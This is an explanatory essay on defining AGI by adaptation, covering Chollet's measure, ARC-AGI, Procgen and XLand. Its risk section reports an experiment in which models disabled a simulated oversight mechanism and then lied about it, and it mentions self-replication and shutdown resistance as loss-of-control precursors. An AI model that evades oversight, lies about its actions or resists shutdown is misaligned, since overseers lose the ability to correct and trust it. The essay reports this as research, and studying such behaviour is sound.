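# Adaptation to unfamiliar environments as the core of general AI autonomy

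## Broad competence, adaptation and autonomy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, but researchers have never agreed on a definition. Some judge a system by how much it can already do, and others by how well it copes with situations that neither its training nor its developers prepared it for. The disagreement matters for safety as well as theory, because an AI system that works unsupervised for long enough will probably encounter something nobody planned for.

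In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did well on a large programming project but poorly on unfamiliar games. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic employee Nicholas Carlini described using 16 copies of the model to write a C compiler, a program that turns code in the programming language C into instructions for a processor. The work took two weeks and about $20,000, with minimal supervision, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026). The resulting 100,000-line compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processor. The next month, the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of machine reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple grid games with no instructions or stated goal. At least two of ten first-time human players had finished each game. Opus 4.6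 scored 0.50%, the best result among the four leading models listed in the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

This contrast needs qualifying. C compilers have existed for half a century, and anyone can read the source code of several. Carlini also had to build the tests, feedback and surrounding software that let the copies work without him (*Link*, 2026, a short blog summary). In the games, the model had no tools, and only its own last reply carried over from one turn to the next. The scoring also penalises wasted moves heavily, so 0.50% is not the share of games the model finished. That result is also out of date, because by November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, while several smaller models remained in single figures.

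### Two views of generality

On the *breadth view*, a system is general to the extent that it is competent across a wide range of known tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI can match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They test ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics and working memory, and weight them equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose scheme appears in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), grade agents on five levels by the breadth of the tasks they have mastered. An agent at level 2 has mastered a family of related tasks, such as board games, and one at level 5 can do every cognitive task that humans can. Such definitions are easy to apply because anyone can list tasks and measure performance on each, although,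 as *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) notes, no list of tasks is ever complete.

On the *adaptation view*, a system is general to the extent that it learns to handle new situations quickly and from little experience. François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, gave this view a formal measure in 2019. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. The reasoning is that developers with unlimited training data can train a system to be skilled at a task, which hides how well the system generalises by itself. Wang's similar definition, also from 2019, describes intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) observes that definitions of this type include their own measure, the speed of adaptation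 to new tasks.

The two views overlap more than their slogans suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues include the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback, and they give a tenth of their score to storing new information in long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero. The two sides disagree largely about how much weight to give learning, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as one part of general intelligence and ARC Prize treats as its definition. Some older definitions fit either view. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that intelligence measures an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) treats this as a definition about adaptation, but an agent could meet it either by learning each environment on arrival or by knowing them all beforehand.

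### Agents, environments and tests

An *agent* is a system that observes its situation and chooses what to do next; each copy of Claude that worked on the compiler was one. An *environment* is the world, simulated or real, that the agent observes and changes by acting, which for those copies was the shared code and its tests. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, define an environment exactly, as a set of rules that a computer can execute:

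$$\mathcal{E} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, \mathcal{O}, \Omega, \mathcal{Y})$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of available actions, and $T$ determines how an action changes the state. $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of possible observations, and $\Omega$ determines what the agent observes in a given state. $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of feedback signals, such as a score or a failed test. An *action* is a single move that affects the environment. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, pressing a key or selecting a cell is an action, but reasoning beforehand is not.

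A *world model* is an agent's internal account of how its environment works, which it uses to predict and plan. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for instance, wrote out the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules in a shorthand of its own, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zhang and colleagues treat the world model as one part of the agent's internal state $M_t$, together with its memory and goals. After each action $a_t$ the agent receives a new observation $o_{t+1}$ and a signal $y_t$, and it revises that state by a learning rule $L$:

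$$M_{t+1} = L(M_t, a_t, o_{t+1}, y_t)$$

In this notation, the dispute over generality is between broad competence, which depends on what $M$ contains before the agent starts, and adaptation, which depends on how good $L$ is. If a language model's trained parameters stay fixed during a test, $L$ can work only through the text and stored reasoning that the model carries from turn to turn.

A model's performance can depend on its *harness*, the software that passes it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

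A *held-out set* is test material that testers keep from a system and its developers until the test. The foundation, for example, has not published 110 of its 135 ARC-AGI-3 games. *Contamination* means that test material, or close imitations of it, has entered a system's training. The foundation reports a likely case from its earlier puzzles, which are given to models as grids of numbers. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers by their correct colours, although the prompt had not mentioned colours or named the test. This is good evidence that the model had learned the format, but because the colour code is public, it is no evidence that the model had been trained on the hidden puzzles. Familiarity with the format may still be enough to spoil a test, because a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results millions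 of times, until little in the hidden set requires adaptation.

### Three kinds of newness

Zhang and colleagues describe a task by its goal, its constraints, its starting conditions and the check that decides success. This description helps separate three meanings of "new", which chess illustrates.

- **A new instance of a known task** has different starting conditions. A player reaches a position that nobody has seen before and still has to checkmate the opponent.
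- **A new task under known rules** has a different goal. In a type of chess problem called a helpmate, both sides cooperate to get one king mated, and the pieces move as they always do.
- **New rules** change the environment itself. The pieces move in ways that the player has to discover by trying.

Zhang and colleagues draw only one line here. They group changed starting conditions with changed goals, and set both apart from changed rules.

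An agent can fail even on a new instance of a familiar task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The rules and the intended goal were the same, but the agent had learned a different goal, which training had not revealed because the coin never moved.

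Whether a change of rules is a real change, from the agent's side, is something that Zhang and colleagues try to make measurable. They compare two environments $E$ and $E'$ by what an agent could observe in them:

$$d_{\text{beh}}(E, E'; H, \Pi) = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

Each $z$ records one observation, one action and one signal, and $H$ is the number of steps. $\Pi$ is a set of strategies for probing the environment, and $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The formula uses the strategy that best distinguishes the two environments. If the distance is zero, the agent can't tell them apart with any strategy in $\Pi$, however different their code. A positive distance is much weaker evidence that an environment is unfamiliar. Swapping the colours in a game changes the observations and so produces a positive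 distance, but someone who knew the original would have almost nothing to learn.

*Physical AI* (2026) offers a more useful criterion than unfamiliarity, which is whether existing competence still suffices. Many unfamiliar conditions require only the reuse of old skills. The paper also counts demonstrations, feedback and manual adjustments among the resources used to adapt, so Carlini's tests and feedback would count among the resources used to build the compiler. Whether a situation is new then depends on the particular system's past. Rules that are new to one agent may be familiar in kind to another that trained on thousands of similar rule sets, and a test designer who controls every detail of a game may know very little about that training.

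### Why autonomy matters for risk

*Autonomy* here means the ability to pursue a goal over many steps without human help, even when something unexpected happens. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) instead defines it as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user. In that sense, a developer can change an agent's autonomy without changing its capability. For example, a company can make a very capable agent ask permission at every step, or let a weak one act without asking. Ability is harder to change after release than the level of independence designers intend, which is a good reason for evaluators to measure ability.

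Adaptation matters when something unexpected happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence from before December 2025, found that agents consistently failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. If poor adaptation helped keep agents from operating alone, a rapid improvement in adaptation would be a warning sign, and a game benchmark could detect it early.

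Evaluators worry about independent operation partly because people have less opportunity to step in before a failure does damage when an agent acts alone. They also worry about specific dangers in AI research and cyber operations. An AI system that could carry out AI research by itself might speed up the development of more capable systems, and the experts behind the safety report think this could hasten *loss of control*, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A cyberattack can take many steps against a target that the attacker does not fully understand, and an autonomous agent would remove the need for a skilled person to carry it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for continuous study and monitoring of models with advanced offensive skills, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in case they are eventually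 used to run fully autonomous cyber agents.

A system might also sustain itself without its operators by acquiring computing power and copying itself to new machines. Switching off the original would then not stop it. The Singapore document includes autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown among the precursors that researchers should track. It treats results on these precursors as evidence about component capabilities, which falls well short of showing that present systems could cause a full loss of control.

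### Capability, propensity and access

According to the safety report, a loss of control requires capability, propensity and access. A *capability* is something a system can do, a *propensity* is something it tends to do, and *access* is what its deployment makes available to it, such as networks, accounts, money and permission to run code. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI adopts part of this distinction. According to BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it lists capabilities such as evading human oversight separately from propensities such as misalignment with human intent.

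Experiments often supply one of these ingredients to study another. The safety report describes an experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. Because the researchers had provided the access and much of the motive, the result is solid evidence that these models can act this way, but it is evidence of a propensity only under those conditions.

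An adaptation score measures only capability, so a model that learns strange games quickly may have neither the tendency nor the opportunity to misuse that skill. A low score is reassuring only if the harm in question requires adaptation. Opus 4.6 scored half a percent on unfamiliar games but needed little supervision over two weeks of familiar work, and some cyberattacks may also be familiar work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly cautions about weak evidence in general, which it says reflects immature evaluation science rather than a finding that the risk is low.

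ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* claims that the ARC-AGI-3 games combine novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, "the same demands real-world tasks make of agents". This argument from resemblance could fail in two ways. A model might score well because it practised on similar games or because a harness handled part of the task. Or it might adapt well in a small, tidy game but go wrong in a long project, where mistakes accumulate and a solution may not exist. Any such test therefore needs evidence that it measures adaptation and that its score predicts whether the system can operate independently.

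## Chollet's 2019 proposal to measure intelligence by how efficiently skills are learned

Most AI tests measure how well a system performs a task, not how it acquired the skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then an engineer at Google, argues that this makes their scores poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase a system's skill by building in knowledge or supplying training data. The programmers of a chess engine give it the rules, a search method and ways to judge a position, so much of its strength comes from their thinking. Training data could produce skill even in a program that only stores examples and answers each new question by copying the answer to the most similar one. With enough examples, it could become very good at almost anything, though it would never generalise beyond the nearest stored example. Generated training worlds, which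 can supply unlimited practice, bring developers closer to having that many examples.

Chollet gives the example of OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play and beat the world champions in 2019. When OpenAI let the public play against it, some players soon found strategies that beat it repeatedly.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Someone who plays chess well has had only one lifetime to practise and began with roughly the same mental equipment as everyone else, so the skill probably reflects an ability to learn. A machine's practice and starting knowledge have no such limits. Chollet concludes that skill at a particular task shows little about a machine's intelligence unless the task is to learn many different tasks.

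### Levels of generalization

Chollet ranks systems by how far they can go beyond what they have already met.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Situations with no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program with every position worked out in advance |
| Local | New examples of a known task, after many similar ones | A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
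| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide family of related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | New tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | A human being |

In 2019, Chollet thought AI research had mastered local generalization and was only starting on broad generalization. Most machine-learning tests at the time measured local generalization, since they drew their training and test examples from the same source.

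He also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developers too. If engineers have written a rule for roadworks, a self-driving car can cope the first time it encounters them because its developers planned for them. Chollet wants tests of what he calls *developer-aware generalization*, in which neither the system nor its developers have encountered the situation before. Hiding the test questions is not enough to ensure this if developers know what kind of question to expect.

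The idea is harder to apply to large language models because nobody has read all the text they are trained on. A model may contain useful knowledge that its developers did not deliberately include and could not list. In principle, Chollet's formula still counts this knowledge, because it covers everything in the system at the start.

### The formula and a worked example

The formula covers a chosen set of tasks, the *scope*. For each task $T$ someone sets a level of skill $\theta_T$ that counts as success. A *curriculum* $C$ is one possible course of training, with all the situations and feedback it contains. With some subscripts dropped, the intelligence of a system is:

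$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

The fraction divides *generalization difficulty* ($GD$) by the sum of *priors* ($P$) and *experience* ($E$). The formula adds up this fraction over the curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, weighting each by its probability $p_C$. It then multiplies the total by the skill level and by $\omega_T$, a weight that reflects how much the task matters and puts different tasks on a common scale. Finally, it averages over all the tasks in the scope.

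To define the three quantities in the fraction, Chollet uses *algorithmic complexity*. The complexity $H(x)$ of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and $H(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when $y$ is available for free. Let $S$ be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, $S_{\text{train}}$ the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training material, and $IS_0$ the system before training. Then:

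$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid S_{\text{train}}, IS_0)}{H(S)} \qquad P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid IS_0)}{H(S)}$$

Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the training material nor the system's starting state supplies. (At one point Chollet seems to describe it as the share that training does explain, but his formula gives the remainder.) It is high when, for example, a self-driving car trains only on dry roads and then has to drive on ice. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains from the start. Knowledge irrelevant to the task doesn't count, so adding a dictionary to a chess engine doesn't raise its priors for chess. Both quantities range from 0 to 1.

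Experience adds up what the system receives during training:

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \big[ H(S \mid IS_t) - H(S \mid IS_t, \text{data}_t) \big]$$

At each step $t$, the term in brackets measures how much the new data could help the system move towards the solution, given its current state. Irrelevant data add nothing to the total, and neither does anything the system has already learned. But useful information that the system fails to learn is counted again the next time it appears, so a slow learner's total can be well above 1.

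In an invented example of how the fraction works, two systems learn the same task to the same skill level. Generalization difficulty is 0.8 and priors are 0.1 for both, but the experience needed is 0.3 for the first and 3.9 for the second.

$$\frac{0.8}{0.1 + 0.3} = 2.0 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.8}{0.1 + 3.9} = 0.2$$

The two systems would score equally on an ordinary test, but the first scores ten times as high on Chollet's measure. Now suppose the first system's developers had built in most of the solution, giving it priors of 0.7. At most 0.3 of the solution would then be left for generalization, and with the same experience the ratio would be at most $0.3 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.3$. Built-in knowledge lowers the score both by reducing the difficulty and by increasing the priors.

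Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because algorithmic complexity is uncomputable. No general procedure can find the length of the shortest program for every object. Even a rough estimate for driving a car or writing a compiler would require a program close to the shortest one that does the task, and a way to tell how much of that program a model's billions of parameters already contain. Someone also has to choose the scope and the weights. In practice, testers hold some of these quantities roughly constant and measure a stand-in for another, as ARC-AGI-3 does by counting actions.

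The formula also leaves out computing time, energy and risk, although Chollet mentions that a measure could include them. A system that tests billions of candidate programs against three examples has used very little experience in Chollet's sense, however much electricity it consumed. Leaving out computation matters because brute-force search can let a machine reach an answer without much insight.

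### Universal intelligence and scarce resources

Two other definitions also make learning central but treat prior knowledge differently. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and looked for what they had in common. Most described someone who pursues goals in surroundings that they do not fully know. Legg and Hutter turned this into a measure of an agent $\pi$:

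$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. The set $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes the formula as a sum of performance over all these environments, with simpler ones counting more. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight.

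The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it has to learn by acting, and learning slowly usually reduces its reward. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but makes mistakes an adult would avoid, is as intelligent as an adult. Their answer, which is close to Chollet's, is that intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. They attribute immediate success on a hard problem to experience, and they note that an agent could eventually succeed just by trying a vast number of possibilities.

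Their formula nevertheless deducts nothing for what the agent knew at the start. The weights add up to a finite total, so some finite list of environments accounts for nearly all of the score. An agent with good behaviour for everything on that list built in would score almost perfectly, although it would still have to work out which environment it was in. The list would be far too long to write, but the formula still differs in principle from Chollet's, which deducts for built-in knowledge. The measure is no easier to calculate than his, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as purely theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

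Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, makes insufficient knowledge and resources part of his definition. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, which sets out Wang's theory, takes *insufficient* to mean that the system is finite, remains open to new information and has to work in real time. A system with all the knowledge and resources its goals require has no need to adapt. The test of whether a system is adaptive is whether it would reach its goal if the future were consistent with its past experience. A system can therefore fail and still count as intelligent if its behaviour made sense given what it had seen.

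A chess program that stores the best move for every possible position gets full credit in the environment of chess under Legg and Hutter's measure. It shows no intelligence under Wang's definition, since it has nothing to adapt to. Chollet's formula also gives it zero, because the program's priors contain the whole solution and leave no generalization difficulty.

Legg and Hutter, discussing an earlier statement of Wang's definition, called a requirement of limited resources "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if every real system has limits, the definition need not mention them, and if a machine without limits were possible, it would be odd to deny that it was intelligent. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests giving slightly more weight to success at tasks, which would bring the definition closer to the way people describe animals and human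 experts as intelligent.

### The case for breadth

The breadth view is better at showing what a system lacks. The framework of Hendrycks and colleagues is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on mental tests. It tests narrow abilities separately so that a strength in one doesn't mask a weakness in another. GPT-5 received full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but 7 points out of 10 for solving unfamiliar problems on the spot, where GPT-4 got none. This profile is more useful to a developer than a single figure for learning efficiency. The framework is also harder to train for than a fixed set of questions, because it lists abilities and testers can measure them with whatever good tests exist at the time.

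*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, rates this approach highly for its long history of test construction and for naming an exact comparison group, the well-educated adult. It adds that the weights, the adaptation of the tests to machines and the rule for certifying a system as AGI are recent decisions that need disclosure.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate performance in every major ability, since an extreme weakness in one usually impairs a person as a whole. It compares several ways to combine the ability scores, and the choice makes a large difference to the total. On the plain average that Hendrycks and colleagues use, GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories lowers its total by only 10 points out of 100. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together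 and takes the tenth root, would reduce its total to zero.

Borrowing tests from psychology has a deeper problem. As Legg and Hutter explain, people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, a pattern psychologists call the *g-factor*. It helps explain why a short test can predict school performance. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. Because it does not follow the human pattern, a century of evidence about people may be little help in predicting anything else from its score. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that their score measures human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and does not directly predict automation.

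OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The best argument for this definition is that the consequences of AI systems depend mostly on what they accomplish. A company that replaces its accountants with AI, or a hospital hit by an AI cyberattack, has little reason to care how the system acquired its skills. Unlike Chollet's definition, OpenAI's also explicitly requires autonomy. A system with the breadth it describes would very likely have to adapt as well, because most jobs regularly involve situations nobody planned for.

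It is hard to establish that a system meets this standard because, as *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* objects, the set of tasks to test keeps growing. Until a system has shown that it can do most work, evaluators have to guess from the work they have seen whether it can do the rest. ARC Prize accepts economic value as a useful goal but rejects it as a measure of intelligence, for the same reason that Chollet rejects skill in general as a measure.

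### Whether efficiency matters if the result is the same

A customer who used the two systems in the worked example would notice no difference between them, which suggests that how efficiently they learned does not matter. The economics of software strengthen this objection. Every person has to learn a skill from scratch, but a developer can train a model once and run a million copies, so even an enormous training cost may be small per copy.

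On the adaptation view, the two systems are equal only at this task and only while it stays the same. If the rules change, the second system may need about thirteen times as much new experience as the first. That is sometimes acceptable, as when a company has several months to retrain its tax software for a new tax code. But an agent that meets an unexpected obstacle halfway through a job, unsupervised and with perhaps one chance to get past it, cannot wait for a new training run. Efficiency therefore matters as a predictor of how well a system will handle change, and only experiments can show how accurate a predictor it is.

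This answer supports less than Chollet claims. It gives a good reason to measure learning, but does not show that a system lacks intelligence if it has a great deal of skill from extensive training data or built-in knowledge. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, one speaker is more cautious, doubting that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but granting that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. That seems right, and the weaker claim is enough for questions of risk. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent could break into a network has to take skill from training data or built-in knowledge seriously, since it does the same damage as skill learned efficiently.

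The two sides disagree most about how many real-world problems training can cover. If developers can train a model on nearly every kind of problem it will face, its slowness at learning new kinds will seldom matter. Chollet thinks the world will always produce situations nobody prepared for. He is surely right that some will remain, but a system could still do most of its work without meeting many of them.

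### Human starting points and human limits

Chollet wants tests to use only *Core Knowledge priors*, an idea from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. These are basic notions that people seem to have from birth or very early childhood. They include objects that persist and don't pass through one another, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and simple geometry such as symmetry and containment. Judging all possible minds by what human infants know can look parochial.

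Part of Chollet's defence is that every method of learning makes some assumptions about the problems it will face, so a fair comparison needs a starting point that humans and machines share. Humans are also the only clear example of extreme generalization to compare against. ARC Prize adds that puzzles in written English would disadvantage people who don't speak English and systems not trained on large amounts of text.

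This makes the comparison fairer to people, but it may still be unfair to machines. Legg and Hutter describe a similar problem in animal research, where rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses. Human experimenters can easily design tests that favour human senses. A language model that receives a coloured grid as rows of digits may fail because it can't easily detect the shapes, even if it could have learned the rule.

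The restriction also applies only to the puzzles. Even when a puzzle contains no English, a model trained on most of the internet still has its knowledge of English and everything else it learned there. The design works only if this extra knowledge does not help solve the puzzles.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and three co-authors go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, denying that humans are general at all. People are good at what evolution required of them and rarely notice how much lies outside that range. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. Bats navigate by echo in ways that people can't.

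Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. In their view, a brain is general in the way a computer is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. LeCun and his co-authors answer that every brain has limited time and memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

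Both claims can be true because they concern different quantities. LeCun and his co-authors also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which says that no single learning method works best on every problem. This is an argument against generality across all conceivable problems, most of which have no pattern to find. It is a much weaker argument against a system that can handle nearly anything people are likely to ask of it, and such a system could reasonably be called general. Chollet had already called human intelligence general only "in a limited sense", which LeCun and his co-authors consider a contradiction in terms.

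The idea of *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* is close to Chollet's view. It is the capacity to adapt so as to exceed humans at any task they can do, and also to learn useful tasks they can't. Its proponents would measure it by the speed of learning and see no reason to use human performance as the standard, since a system that improves by playing against itself can overtake people without imitating them.

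But they leave "useful" undefined, so someone still has to decide which tasks count. They criticise breadth definitions for requiring an endless list of tasks, and the same criticism partly applies to their own definition. A tester can sample new tasks instead of trying them all, but has to decide what to sample from. Chollet's scope and weights $\omega_T$ at least make this choice explicit.

### The ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles

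Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be, for instance, to fill every empty closed shape with yellow. The solver then receives a new grid and has to produce its partner with every cell correct. The original set had 400 training puzzles and 600 evaluation puzzles, 200 of them private.

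The design roughly follows the formula. The rules rely on Core Knowledge, which is meant to keep useful priors about equal. The small number of examples limits experience within each puzzle, and because every puzzle has its own rule, solving one should help little with the next. However, the score is only the share of puzzles solved and does not measure priors, experience before the test or generalization difficulty.

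Chollet acknowledged ARC's weaknesses. He had no measure of how far the evaluation puzzles differed from the training puzzles, and he suspected that the set might be too small and too uniform. He also had not shown that success on ARC predicts success at anything else. Psychologists normally require such evidence for an intelligence test, and Legg and Hutter list predictive power among the properties a good test needs.

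ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with the same format but harder puzzles that often combine several rules or make a rule depend on its context. Keeping the format left the test open to the kind of preparation Chollet had warned about. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colour code without being prompted, which suggests that at least one model had learned the format. In terms of the formula, such a model starts with higher priors, and if it has practised on thousands of imitations, each hidden puzzle also requires less generalization. The percentage score does not account for either change, so a rise could come from better learning, more practice with similar puzzles, or both.

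Even a puzzle that nobody could have prepared for would test only part of what an autonomous agent needs. It presents all the evidence at once, so the solver never has to decide what to try in order to find out more.

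## Procgen and XLand: training and testing in generated worlds

In a game, unlike a grid puzzle, an agent has to act to find out how things work. But it can also win by memorising, because a sequence of moves that wins a level once will often win it again. For years, the standard game test in AI was a set of old Atari games in which agents kept meeting nearly identical situations, so researchers couldn't easily tell whether a high score came from skill or memory. *Procedural generation*, in which an algorithm produces the levels, lets them tell the difference by testing an agent on levels it has never played.

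### Seeds, levels and the generalization gap

A level generator is a program that turns a number, called a *seed*, into a level. The seed fixes every random choice the program makes, such as where the walls go and where the enemies start, so a seed always produces the same level, and two seeds almost never produce the same one. Researchers train an agent on levels from a limited number of seeds, say 500, and then test it on levels drawn from everything the generator can produce. There are so many possible levels that the agent will rarely see one of its training levels in the test.

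The *generalization gap* is the difference between an agent's average score on its training levels and its average score on levels from the whole supply:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(z_i) \; - \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[R(z)\big]$$

Here $z_1, \dots, z_N$ are the training seeds, $R(z)$ is the agent's expected score on the level made from seed $z$, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over all seeds. To compare games with different scoring, researchers rescale each score so that 0 is roughly the worst possible result and 1 is roughly the best. An agent that averages 0.9 on its training levels and 0.5 on new ones has a gap of 0.4. An agent that averages 0.1 on both has no gap, but only because it has learned almost nothing.

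### The Procgen Benchmark

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced OpenAI's Procgen Benchmark, a set of 16 arcade-style games, each with its own level generator. All the games use the same 15 actions and show the agent a small colour image. They mainly require the agent to recognise what is on the screen and react to it, and the designers deliberately kept the need for memory and exploration low.

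The agents learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes its behaviour to get more. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, giving each agent 200 million steps of play regardless of the set's size. Agents trained on small sets did much better on those levels than on new ones in almost every game. In some games, the gap closed only when agents trained on as many as 10,000 levels.

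Once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised the *training* score in many games, even though the agent then practiced each level less. The researchers attribute this to a natural progression of difficulty in large sets, which lets the agent apply what it learns on one level to others.

The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, much as Atari games present them. The agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be progressing. When the researchers shuffled the order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the games in general. This is the paper's best evidence that high scores on fixed games could be misleading.

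Larger neural networks learned faster and generalised better, but *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still describes significant generalisation gaps in all 16 games for leading training methods. These results used a standard test that allows 500 training levels, or 200 in an easier version.

A closed gap between training and test scores is weaker evidence of adaptation than it appears. As the number of training levels grows, a new level is more likely to resemble one the agent has already played, so the test becomes easier as the agent improves. In Chollet's terms, generalization difficulty falls while experience rises. Ten thousand levels is also a lot of practice for one arcade game, so the score after training on 500 levels is more informative.

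Even with 500 levels, Procgen tests only new instances of a known task. The agent trains separately on each game, and a new level has the same controls, objects and aim as the old ones. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition in which the organisers added four games hidden from the entrants. This made it harder to tune a training method to the games, but a method that can learn many games from scratch does not necessarily produce an agent that can transfer its skill from one game to another. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* and conclude that success on held-out levels does not by itself show transfer between games.

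### XLand: many goals in many worlds

DeepMind tried to train one agent for a whole space of games. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built XLand, a simulated 3D space in which players move around, carry objects and use simple gadgets. Each task combines three parts:

- **A world**, which is the landscape and the starting positions of the players and objects. A generator assembles the landscape from ready-made tiles.
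- **A game**, which gives every player a goal. Goals consist of simple statements about the world, such as "the purple sphere is near the black pyramid", joined by "and", "or" and "not".
- **The other players**, which are usually earlier agents with goals of their own.

Hide and seek, for example, needs only two short goals. The seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is to stay out of the seeker's sight. A player earns one point for every step on which its goal is true, up to 900 in a two-minute game. The agent sees its own goal and a first-person view of the world, but not the other players' goals or its own points.

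Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. Before training on a task, the system therefore made ten trial runs with the current agent and ten with a player that pressed buttons at random. It kept the task only if three conditions held:

1. The agent rarely got a high score, so it still had something to learn.
2. The agent reliably beat the random player, so the task was not out of reach.
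3. The random player did badly, so points did not come by luck.

The system trained several agents at once and adjusted the thresholds for these conditions during training, copying the settings of the agents that did best. It repeated this process for five generations, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. In one experiment, removing task selection lowered performance by about 65%.

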